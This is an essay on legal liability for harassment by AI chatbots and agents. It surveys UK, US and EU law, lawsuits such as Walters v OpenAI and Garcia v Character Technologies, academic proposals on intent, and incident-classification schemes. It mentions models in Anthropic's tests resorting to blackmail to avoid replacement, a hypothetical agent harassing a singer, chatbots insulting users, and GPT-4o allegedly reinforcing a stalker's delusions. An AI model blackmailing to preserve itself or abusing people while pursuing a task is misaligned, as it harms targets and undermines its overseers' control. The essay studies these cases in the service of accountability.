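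No reported English judgment yet seems to apply *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* to a chatbot or an AI agent. A digest of the case lists four later decisions that cite it. They concern a manager, military officers, a financial regulator and a firm of investigators, and none appears to be about messages that a machine composed.

A company facing such a claim could rely on *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), in which Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court called harassment a "persistent and deliberate course of unreasonable and oppressive conduct" and said that harassers target their victims. If harassment must be deliberate and targeted, a claim over a chatbot's unforeseen stream of insults could fail. But *Hayes* concerned a man who said he was trying to expose crime, so Lord Sumption did not need to decide whether harassment can be accidental. Under the Act's wording, it is enough that the harasser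 ought to have known the conduct was harassment. Jacob's reading fits that wording better, though a defendant could still cite Lord Sumption's remarks against it.

The claimant would also have to attribute the messages to the company directly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in a 2026 statement that an AI system has no legal personhood. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI tool as an employer is for a member of staff. The statement covers civil liability in general and, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, concentrates on unintended harm. A claimant could still argue, as Sedley's words suggest, that what a company's system sends is the company's own conduct.

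### Laws that can be met by effect alone

Section 26 of the Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that has "the purpose or effect" of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. A single serious incident can meet this definition. According to the Act's official notes, the definition also covers unwanted conduct of a sexual nature. When a claimant relies on effect, the tribunal must consider how the victim perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

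Suppose an employer's chatbot tells a disabled member of staff that people like her are a burden on the team. She could prove harassment without showing that anyone meant it or could have foreseen it, but she would have to show that the remark had the required effect, which seems easy, and that a person covered by the Act engaged in the conduct.

Crowther (2025), in *Will Employers Be Liable For Harassment By An AI Tool*, thinks the claimant would probably fail on the second point. If a manager had used the AI system to draft the remark and then sent it, the manager would have harassed her and the employer would be vicariously liable. If the chatbot sent it unaided, there would be no human harasser for whose conduct the employer could be vicariously liable. Crowther also doubts that she could sue the supplier, since supplying a tool is not the unwanted conduct. He leaves open whether a tribunal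 might treat the chatbot's output as the employer's own conduct. *Ferguson* supports treating it that way, because British Gas could not avoid a trial by arguing that the letters came from a computer, although the case concerned a different Act.

Parliament has since passed the Employment Rights Act 2025, which makes employers liable for harassment by third parties unless they have taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The change does little for the member of staff, because a third party must also be a person. Users of a companion chatbot may have a more direct claim, because the Equality Act forbids businesses to harass the people they serve. A Replika user in Britain who received unwanted sexual messages could therefore argue that the provider had harassed them through its product. The provider would reply that an unpredictable message was not its conduct, or that it was not reasonable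 for the message to have the effect the user described. The second reply would be weak if the user had refused such messages several times.

One British case came close to testing an automated system under section 26. In *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, a Black delivery driver brought Employment Tribunal claims of racial harassment, victimisation and indirect discrimination over facial-recognition checks that required drivers to photograph themselves in real time. According to Personnel Today, the checks led to Pa Edrissa Manjang's suspension. A judge refused to strike out the claim in 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in 2023, but Uber Eats settled before a 17-day hearing. As in *Ferguson*, the claim was allowed to proceed but ended without a finding of liability.

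American law treats workplace harassment as a form of discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The statute forbids employers to discriminate in the conditions of employment "because of" a worker's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, though it does not use the word "harassment". In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that this ban covers abuse "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to change the conditions of a victim's job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1980 guidelines apply a purpose-or-effect test to sexual conduct at work.

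The defendant under Title VII is the employer, and what it must have known depends on who did the harassing. For harassment by a colleague, the victim normally has to show that the employer knew or should have known and failed to act. In *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), a federal appeals court held that an employer is liable for harassment by a customer only if it wanted the harassment or was substantially certain that it would happen. Courts have not settled whether a workplace chatbot is more like a colleague, an outsider or the employer's own voice. If judges in the region covered by *Bivens* compared it to a customer, an effect-based claim would again require direct or oblique intent, here on the employer's part.

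A Title VII claim could also fail if the harassment was not "because of" a protected trait such as sex or race. A chatbot that calls every employee pathetic is cruel but does not discriminate. If a chatbot directs sexual remarks mainly at women, comparing its messages to men and women could show that it treats women worse, without any inquiry into its intent.

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 bars American debt collectors from conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse any person". If an AI system threatened a debtor on a collector's behalf, a court would ask how such messages naturally affect the people who receive them. The debtor could sue the collector without identifying any employee who intended or foresaw the threats. But the same section lists examples of harassment, and the one about repeated telephone calls does require "intent to annoy,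 abuse, or harass".

The collector has a defence if it shows that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. Intent is therefore part of a defence that the collector must prove. The statute mainly covers firms that collect debts owed to others, so an American in Lisa Ferguson's position, pursued by her former gas company in its own name, would usually have no claim under it.

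ILO Convention 190, a treaty adopted in 2019, has the widest definition. It covers "unacceptable behaviours and practices" at work, "whether a single occurrence or repeated", that "aim at, result in, or are likely to result in" physical, psychological, sexual or economic harm. The convention expressly includes communications through information technology. The definition does not mention a harasser, so an employer's practice of letting a chatbot insult its staff could fall within it. But the convention creates duties only for the governments that ratify it, which have to write their own laws, so an employee who sued a company under the convention alone would normally fail. The United Kingdom has ratified it and the United States has not.

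### Why some harassment laws keep intent

Legislators could make every harassment law depend on effects, so that courts would not need to find a mind behind an AI system's messages. American courts resist this in criminal cases mainly to protect speech. Justice Elena Kagan explained in *Counterman* that if people can go to prison for how others read their words, they will avoid saying things that are not threats because, in SCOTUSblog's summary, they would not want to risk a misunderstanding. For example, a singer might drop a violent lyric, or a protester might tone down an angry placard.

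Kagan chose recklessness as a compromise. Requiring a purpose to threaten would protect more speech, but it would let off people who knew how frightening they were. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough in Counterman's case because he had repeatedly contacted a woman who did not want to hear from him. A rule against such contact is less likely to punish someone for a single clumsy remark. Her reasoning supports laws that require a course of conduct, even where their mental element is fairly low.

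Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and would have kept the objective test. She pointed out that a delusional speaker may not realise that a message is threatening, a devious one may pretend not to have realised, and a lucky one may leave no evidence either way. AI agents strengthen her objection. An operator who wants to frighten someone can give an agent a combative personality and a broad task, never read its messages, and then truthfully say that the threat came as a surprise. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had suspected what might happen, and the operator can largely avoid creating evidence of that.

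The argument about deterring speech also changes when a machine composes the words. A chatbot does not censor itself out of fear of prison, but its company might make it refuse to write crime fiction or discuss threats, which would be a loss to users. American law has not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that she was not prepared to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech at that early stage of the case.

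Fair warning is another reason for requiring intent. "Harass" is a vague word, and people should be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison. Someone who sets out to torment another person can hardly claim to be surprised by a prosecution. The US Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a mental element can make up for some vagueness in a law. The argument is strongest for an operator whose agent unexpectedly insults a stranger. It is much weaker once the stranger has complained, because the complaint is a warning, as Ferguson's letters and phone calls were to British Gas.

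A conviction also brings punishment and public condemnation, which seem to call for more fault than an order to pay compensation does. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about violent posts on Facebook, the Supreme Court refused to let a federal threats conviction rest only on how a reasonable person would read the posts. English law, by contrast, allows a harassment conviction without proof that the defendant was aware that the conduct amounted to harassment, but it guards against prosecutions over trivial matters by limiting the offence to repeated conduct that is oppressive and unacceptable.

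These reasons for requiring intent protect the people and companies who might face punishment. They are weak when a target only wants the messages to stop and the company running the system to pay for the distress, since a company does not go to prison and can read complaints and change its product. They are much stronger when a prosecutor wants to imprison an operator for messages that an agent wrote overnight. Three statutes follow a similar division. The effect-based rules in the Equality Act and the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act normally lead to damages, while the federal cyberstalking statute requires intent for an offence that can bring years in prison.

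## Who answers for an AI system's harassment

Suppose again that an operator tells an AI agent to promote a band, and the agent sends a rival singer a hundred contemptuous messages. She can't sue the software, and if the operator neither asked for the messages nor read them, she will struggle to prove that the operator meant to harass her. To get compensation, she needs a legal theory that makes a person or company liable for the messages. A court could judge the people behind the agent by a standard of reasonable care, attribute the agent's apparent purpose to them, or treat the agent as a defective product. Some scholars would also consider making the agent itself answerable.

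### Reasonable care in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the premise that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that rules requiring intent could then let people escape liability by giving a job to a machine. They propose an objective standard like the one in negligence. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human, they would require whoever designs, maintains or uses the AI system to take reasonable care. If a human doing the same job would owe a higher duty, as a trustee does, a company that used AI for it would owe that duty too.

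The singer could argue that the operator failed to supervise the agent, since a reasonable person would probably read some of its messages before letting it send a hundred. She might also have a claim against the company that offered the agent as a service, for example if earlier customers had complained that it attacked their competitors and the company had done nothing.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the main reason for requiring intent does not apply to machines. Justice Kagan feared in *Counterman* that people would censor themselves, but an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear. Ayres and Balkin add that listeners' interests don't change this, since courts do not excuse a malicious libel just because people want to read it. Their reasoning is convincing for an agent that writes to strangers, but less so for a chatbot that writes fiction on request, because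 the company pays the damages and might respond by removing dark material that adult users want.

A finding of negligence also may not satisfy the singer, because it does not establish that anyone harassed her. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal in detail only to defamation and copyright, where defendants normally pay money. If a court replaced intent with negligence in the US federal cyberstalking statute, a careless operator could go to prison.

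### Attributing the agent's purpose to a person

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's article as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They reply that intent in law has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a contract to sell a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. In the same way, a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional under one legal rule and attribute it to the person or company the agent was acting for.

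Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

- autonomy and initiative, such as choosing its own means to a broad goal
- persistence towards a goal when obstacles arise
- a design that leads people to trust the system or become attached to it
- opacity, meaning that even the designers can't explain or reconstruct what it did
- the setting, with a lower threshold where the risks are high or the users are vulnerable, as children are

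The agent's autonomy supports the singer's case, and so does its persistence if it found new ways to reach her after she blocked it, but she never trusted it. The woman whose companion chatbot called her pathetic can't show persistence from a single insult, but she can point out that the company designed the chatbot to win her trust.

Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of anything like a purpose. The other factors are reasons to make a company pay. For example, being unable to explain why an agent produced an insult does not make it more likely that the agent meant it. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish that an intention exists, and they expect some systems to meet the threshold in civil cases but not in criminal ones. Still, if a court relied mainly on users' loneliness to hold that a chatbot had "intentionally" harassed someone, many people would wrongly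 conclude that the chatbot had aimed to hurt.

A related proposal uses the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts treat an AI system's goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a sign of how much care its makers took. Investigators would look for those goals in technical records, such as the rewards used in training. A court would then trace each party's influence and divide responsibility among the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

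Mukherjee and Chang think that rewarding an AI system for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, and that a goal of maximising engagement "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content. By the same reasoning, if a company learned that insults prolonged conversations with its companion chatbot and then rewarded the chatbot for long conversations, its training records might be evidence against it.

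The method is less reliable the more a system's goals differ from its makers' goals. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of a level although its trainers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. An agent could also acquire a hostile goal that nobody wanted. The proxy for foresight is too broad if courts apply it literally. Mukherjee and Chang would count what a model absorbed from its training data as a warning to its developer, but a large language model has absorbed descriptions of almost every kind of harm. A log in which the agent predicted the singer's distress before writing to her would be much better evidence of foresight, at least against an operator who could have read it.

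### How much the disagreement matters

The table compares what the singer would have to prove under each proposal.

| | Reasonable care | Attributed purpose | Operational Agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role of the agent's apparent purpose | Usually none | A reason to treat its messages as intentional | Evidence of what the people behind it wanted |
| What the singer must prove | The defendant failed to take reasonable care | The agent's conduct counts as intentional under the five factors, and it was acting for the defendant | The agent's goals, predictions and safeguards point to the defendant's own fault |
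| A careful operator whose agent harasses her anyway | Normally not liable, unless the law imposes strict liability | Possibly liable, as an employer is for an employee | Normally not liable |

Although Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as "without intentions", they, like Gervais and Nay, would let a court ascribe an intention where a rule needs one. Under their approach, the court would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Both pairs also insist that humans and companies should pay.

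The proposals differ over the grounds for finding an intention. Ayres and Balkin would presume that the agent intended the singer's distress if it was foreseeable, even if it was only a side effect of promoting the band. Like Ashton's implicit-aim condition, this presumption removes the distinction between aims and side effects. Gervais and Nay's factors at least concern what the agent did, so the operator could reply that the agent had persisted in promoting the band, not in hurting her. A reasonable-care standard, however, is fairer to operators because their liability depends on what they did or failed to do.

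A singer who wants compensation would do better to base her claim on a failure to take reasonable care, because she can win without proving anything about the agent's goals. Attributed purpose is more useful when a statute requires intent and the court cannot substitute carelessness. Even then, the court ought to insist on evidence that the agent pursued her distress as an end or a means, which none of the five factors requires.

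### The search for fault in Walters v. OpenAI

A libel case in the US state of Georgia tested what happens when nobody at a company knew what its chatbot would write. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. It accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open links, but after more attempts it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

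Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had repeatedly shown him warnings about errors. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Either point would have defeated his claim, but the ruling on fault matters more for harassment.

As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is false. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. The company's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough to prove actual malice.

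Walters could not prove negligence either. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not challenge an expert who testified that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors. He argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability.

Cason asked whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the particular output at issue. If other courts did the same in cases about threats, a company that knew its chatbot occasionally threatened someone would not be reckless about any individual threat. A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind them, however. The result could also change once a target has complained, because someone at the company may then know about the messages to that person.

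Ayres and Balkin, who mentioned the lawsuit before Cason ruled, would judge a language model's statements by whether the developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering harmful output, testing the model and updating it, rather than by whether anyone acted with actual malice. That test would have made Walters's task easier, but he would still have needed evidence of a better design. Goldman also points out that OpenAI, because of its prominence, largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

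The warnings that helped OpenAI would be less useful in a harassment case. A user who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes has reason to doubt its claim that a man stole money, but a warning that a companion chatbot may be cruel does much less to reduce the hurt of its insults. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) thinks that a similar libel claim could fail in England because the statement must seriously harm the claimant's reputation, and adds that it is still unclear who, if anyone, legally publishes an AI system's words.

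### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone knew of the danger. Megan Garcia relied partly on this theory when she sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations, some of them sexual, with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life.

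In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, so she did not find anyone liable. On negligence, she held that the defendants owed a duty to reduce the danger if they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On product liability, she held that Garcia could treat Character.AI as a product when she complained about the app's design, but not about ideas or expressions within it. Her design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content.

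The claim closest to harassment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed. Florida allows people to sue on this ground if someone deliberately or recklessly causes them severe distress through outrageous conduct. Conway dismissed the claim because such cases typically require offensive physical contact, and everything here happened through a phone or other device. The conduct was also directed at Setzer, not at his mother, who was not present. Conway therefore did not have to decide whose state of mind would count. A singer in Florida who received a hundred contemptuous messages might lose for the same lack of physical contact, even if a human had sent them out of spite.

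Another claim relied on a Florida statute that prohibits "intentionally" simulating sexual activity live online when the person knows or should know that a child under 16 is watching. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the chatbot's messages counted as simulated sexual activity. If the case had gone to trial, the court might have had to decide whether a company can act "intentionally" through messages that no employee wrote.

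That trial did not happen. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle several such cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The company behind Character.AI then declared bankruptcy in October (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). A right to compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay, which is one reason to consider compulsory insurance or a pooled compensation fund, as Gervais and Nay suggest.

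Gervais and Nay treat *Garcia* as proof that courts can deal with artificial agents without making them legal persons. That seems right, but the case supports Ayres and Balkin's view at least as much. Conway could rule on the defendants' design choices and the risks they could foresee without deciding whether the chatbot's conduct was intentional.

### Distress caused by a defective product

Conway's distinction between design and expression makes many harassment claims hard to bring as product claims. "You're pathetic" is expression, so a claimant would do better to complain about a feature that failed. Some Replika users reported that a stop phrase did not work, and such a failure looks like a defect in the ordinary sense, regardless of what the next message says.

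The kind of harm is also an obstacle, because product liability developed mainly for injured bodies and damaged property, and American courts are cautious about awarding damages for distress alone. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, however, covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who developed depression after months of abuse from a companion chatbot could therefore have a claim, but feeling upset or humiliated would not be enough on its own.

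The directive also lets courts presume that a product was defective if a claimant shows that a defect is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. That would help someone who has no access to a chatbot's training records. But the directive's preamble excludes information from what counts as a product, so a company may argue that an insult is only information. The claimant's best answer is that the defect lies in the software that produced the insult. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect volunteers who write programs for running agents.

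The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, but later withdrew it. People who sue for carelessness still depend mainly on national law.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, criticizes strict liability, arguing that courts notice the people an AI system harms but overlook those it helps. Companies might then withhold systems that do more good than harm. This objection has some force for a general-purpose assistant that gives one cruel reply in millions, but little against liability for a broken stop phrase, which the company can fix without withdrawing the chatbot.

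### A stalking victim's claim against OpenAI

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her. According to her complaint, the model GPT-4o supported his delusion that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that he was a "level 10 in sanity" when she urged him to see a professional. She also alleges that it wrote dozens of reports about her that imitated psychological assessments, including one that gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Doe does not have his chat logs, so she bases these allegations largely on documents and emails that he sent.

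Doe says that OpenAI had two warnings. In August 2025 its automated system shut down the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee reviewed and restored it. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action. She alleges that it then did nothing. The police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

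The man chose the target, so most of the abuse was user-directed, although Doe alleges that ChatGPT's answers strengthened his hostility and gave it false scientific authority. She is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unfair business practices and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person one should know is likely to misuse it), but not for harassment. Her claims do not require her to prove that ChatGPT, or anyone at OpenAI, wanted to hurt her.

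Doe's negligence case looks stronger than Walters's on what OpenAI knew, if she can prove what she alleges. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have anticipated one false reply, whereas Doe says she told the company who was harassing her and how.

### When a defendant blames the machine

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company in a case like these cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

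Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The singer would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, because the law does not create a new right to sue. It mainly rules out the sort of excuse that the English Court of Appeal rejected when British Gas blamed its computer for the letters to Lisa Ferguson.

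Legislators could also create a crime aimed at people who supply or run dangerous systems. Gervais and Nay suggest offences modelled on endangerment. These would cover anyone who knowingly exposes others to a substantial and unjustifiable danger by deploying an AI system. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant intended a particular harm. The offence could reach a company that kept supplying a chatbot after learning that stalkers found it easy to use against their victims.

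An endangerment offence covering AI harassment would be fairer than punishing operators for messages they did not foresee, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew of the danger. But existing endangerment laws usually concern death or serious bodily injury. A version for harassment would have to define how much distress counts as a danger, and a vague definition could make companies refuse harmless requests for fiction or advice about abusive relationships.

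### Making the system itself answerable

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime if it met the conduct and mental elements of the offence. He suggested equivalents of human punishments, such as deleting the software in place of the death penalty, or taking it out of use for a period in place of imprisonment. In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that punishing AI systems was not incoherent and might bring some benefits, but that more modest changes to the law governing humans were preferable.

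Other scholars would give an AI system a limited form of legal personhood so that it could pay compensation. Mukherjee and Chang describe one proposal in which the system would resemble a limited company and have to carry insurance, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The European Parliament recommended in 2017 that the EU explore "electronic" personhood for the most sophisticated robots, but EU advisory bodies rejected the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI.

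The main objection to holding the agent itself liable is that this would protect its operator. If the singer could sue only the agent, the operator might leave it with no money and avoid paying. Gervais and Nay add that any money would come from the developer or deployer anyway, and that an AI system can turn into a "different" person. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so a court that wanted to punish the agent would have to decide whether to delete its personality file, stop it from using one of the models, or both.

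Gervais and Nay also argue that a legal system cannot punish, deter or shame an AI system. Deterrence may be more feasible than they suggest, since some models in Anthropic's tests responded to the threat of being replaced. But they resorted to blackmail to avoid it, so a threat of deletion might change an agent's behaviour without making it more law-abiding.

Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intentional conduct to an AI system does not make it a legal person, because the attribution applies to one legal rule at a time, leaves a human or company liable, and gives the system no right to own property or sue. They compare this to how courts treat dangerous animals, whose owners can be liable even though nobody puts the animal on trial.

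An AI system can also have duties without being punished or granted rights. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "law-following AI". Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the operator told them to. This could prevent harassment instead of only compensating victims, but an agent can't easily follow a law whose application depends on intent or on what a reasonable person would think. It would need a rule it could apply before sending a message, such as not contacting anyone who has asked it to stop.

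### Finding the operator

A target with a good claim against an operator may not know whom to sue. Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

Courts have some ways to identify anonymous wrongdoers. An American claimant can often sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to make a website or internet provider hand over account records. An English court can order a third party mixed up in wrongdoing to disclose who was responsible. In a case like Rathbun's, the claimant might start with GitHub, trace an email address to the company that sold access to the model, and seek payment details there. Each step costs money and may turn up false information. If the operator runs a downloaded model on a home computer, no model company has records to hand over.

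In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues examined how to make agents easier to trace. An agent could carry an identifier showing which system is acting and perhaps who is responsible for it, and the deployer could keep a log of its actions. If an identified agent sent an abusive message to a website, the site's operator would then know where to send a complaint. Gervais and Nay would also require records of which version of a system was running, and would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled an AI system but could not reconstruct what it had done, though that penalty works only after the claimant has found a defendant.

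Identifiers would work best against careless operators, who have no particular reason to remove them. Someone who wants to harass a stranger could strip the identifier or have the agent pose as a human. Websites could refuse to admit agents without an identifier, but they might have to check everyone's identity to detect agents posing as humans. That would expose people with good reasons for anonymity, including people hiding from stalkers. As a compromise, the website could receive only a code, while a separate organisation kept the operator's name and released it under a court order.

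If the operator can't be found, the target may try to sue the website that carries the abuse. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content provided by others. GitHub could probably rely on it for a post by a user's agent. The singer might therefore have no one to sue over messages from an untraceable agent, although the website could still delete them and close the agent's account. Gervais and Nay argue that a company whose own chatbot writes the abuse has a much weaker claim to section 230 protection, because the words do not come from a third party.

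## Classifying AI-caused harm by effect or by goal

A website that deletes an AI agent's abusive messages can still record the incident, even if nobody finds the operator. It could classify the incident by its effect (a singer received a hundred contemptuous messages) or by the goal behind it (to promote a rival band). People who maintain databases of AI incidents, write rules for AI companies or test new models face the same choice. It determines which cases they group together and what they try to fix.

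### How databases record intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 earlier documents and sorts them using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records which entity caused the risk (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by kind of harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

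The Causal Taxonomy classifies a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". This definition covers both direct and oblique intent. An agent that uses a maintainer's distress to get its code accepted would therefore get the same label as one that merely foresees her distress.

The earlier documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and did not make intent clear for the rest. These figures describe what experts have written about, not how often the harms occur. The researchers recorded intent as each document presented it, without inferring it themselves.

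Some categories in the Domain Taxonomy depend on intent, although the taxonomy is meant to describe effects. An insult from a chatbot fits "exposure to toxic content". If a user ordered the insult, it fits better under "malicious actors", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page explains as "intentional misuse". If an agent sent it for its own purposes, it could go under AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Because the researchers assigned each risk only to its most relevant category, the same insult could appear in any of these three, and someone counting abusive messages would have to search them all.

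The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, including MIT's. Software has applied the MIT categories to 988 incidents. According to the database's *MIT* page, the software attributed 699 of them mainly to an AI system, 281 to a human and 8 to something else. It labelled 416 incidents intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither.

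At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have had an AI system as their main cause, even if every incident with a human or other cause was intentional (416 − 281 − 8). This doesn't establish that AI systems deliberately harmed people, because the cause and intent labels don't show who intended the harm. The page's example of an intentional risk is a system that someone "intentionally programmed to act deceptively". There, the AI system is the main cause, but the programmer had the intent.

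Under an older scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two annotators separately judged whether the system in each incident had acted roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 4 incidents as deliberate or expected, 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which uses newer automated labels, puts the intentional share much higher, at about half.

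Some of this difference is real, because the database now contains many deepfake videos, which people usually make on purpose. But the share of incidents without a clear answer fell from 24% under the older scheme to about 1% in the set of 988, and news reports probably have not become that much more informative about motives. The software may often have assigned an answer where a careful human would have recorded "unclear".

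CSET has since published another scheme. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents and identified six ways in which harm comes about:

| Intentional | Unintentional |
| --- | --- |
| Someone designs a system to do harm | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| A user misuses an ordinary system | Human supervisors fail to catch a problem |
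| An attacker tampers with a system | A working system does harm because it doesn't suit its setting |

Each intentional route requires a human who means harm. Hoffmann classifies threats that generative AI systems made against users as system failures, a category for behaviour that developers, deployers and users generally did not expect. *Astra* (2026) also records intent, and its example of intentional harm is state-sponsored disinformation. Neither scheme has a category for an AI system's own hostile aims.

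Hoffmann separates the categories for a practical reason. Regulators can ban an app that a developer built to make fake nude images, but banning a general image generator that a user misused would also stop its harmless uses. Hoffmann also accepts that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness falling between intentional and unintentional harm. Outsiders rarely know what a company's staff considered before a release, so Hoffmann counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

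The editors of the AI Incident Database avoid most of these difficulties when deciding what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They include accidental, negligent and malicious harm, and usually leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description. The harm must be more than ordinary friction, so a user's annoyance is not enough, but brief damage to someone's reputation can be.

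### Screening messages by their wording

AI companies also classify harassment when they screen users' messages and models' replies. OpenAI's moderation tool has a category for content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", and another for harassment that includes violence or serious harm. Google's harassment filter for Gemini covers negative or harmful comments about people's identity or protected attributes. A message can fit these categories even if nobody meant to hurt anyone and nobody was hurt.

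These tools therefore classify messages by wording, which is only a rough guide to effect or goal. "I keep thinking about kissing you" contains no abusive words, but it may be harassment if the user has already told the chatbot to stop five times. A filter that checks one message at a time would let it through. The same filter might block a villain's threat in a story the user asked for.

Social media companies have a similar problem with human users, according to *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025), which compares platforms' policies with research on software for detecting hate speech and cyberbullying. Instagram may allow users to share hate speech to challenge it, but asks them to make that purpose clear. TikTok's policy covers content that "intends to or does attack" a person or group because of traits such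 as race or religion, which amounts to a purpose-or-effect test.

Detection software learns from posts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. Wang and colleagues examined 42 papers describing collections of these posts. Only 20 mentioned intent in connection with the labelling, 15 gave the labellers any context, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Three did all of these. They also reviewed 168 papers on the detection software itself. Information about the user was the most common kind of context, and only 16 papers used it. One widely available detector marked a joking threat to kill someone over dirty dishes as toxic and threatening.

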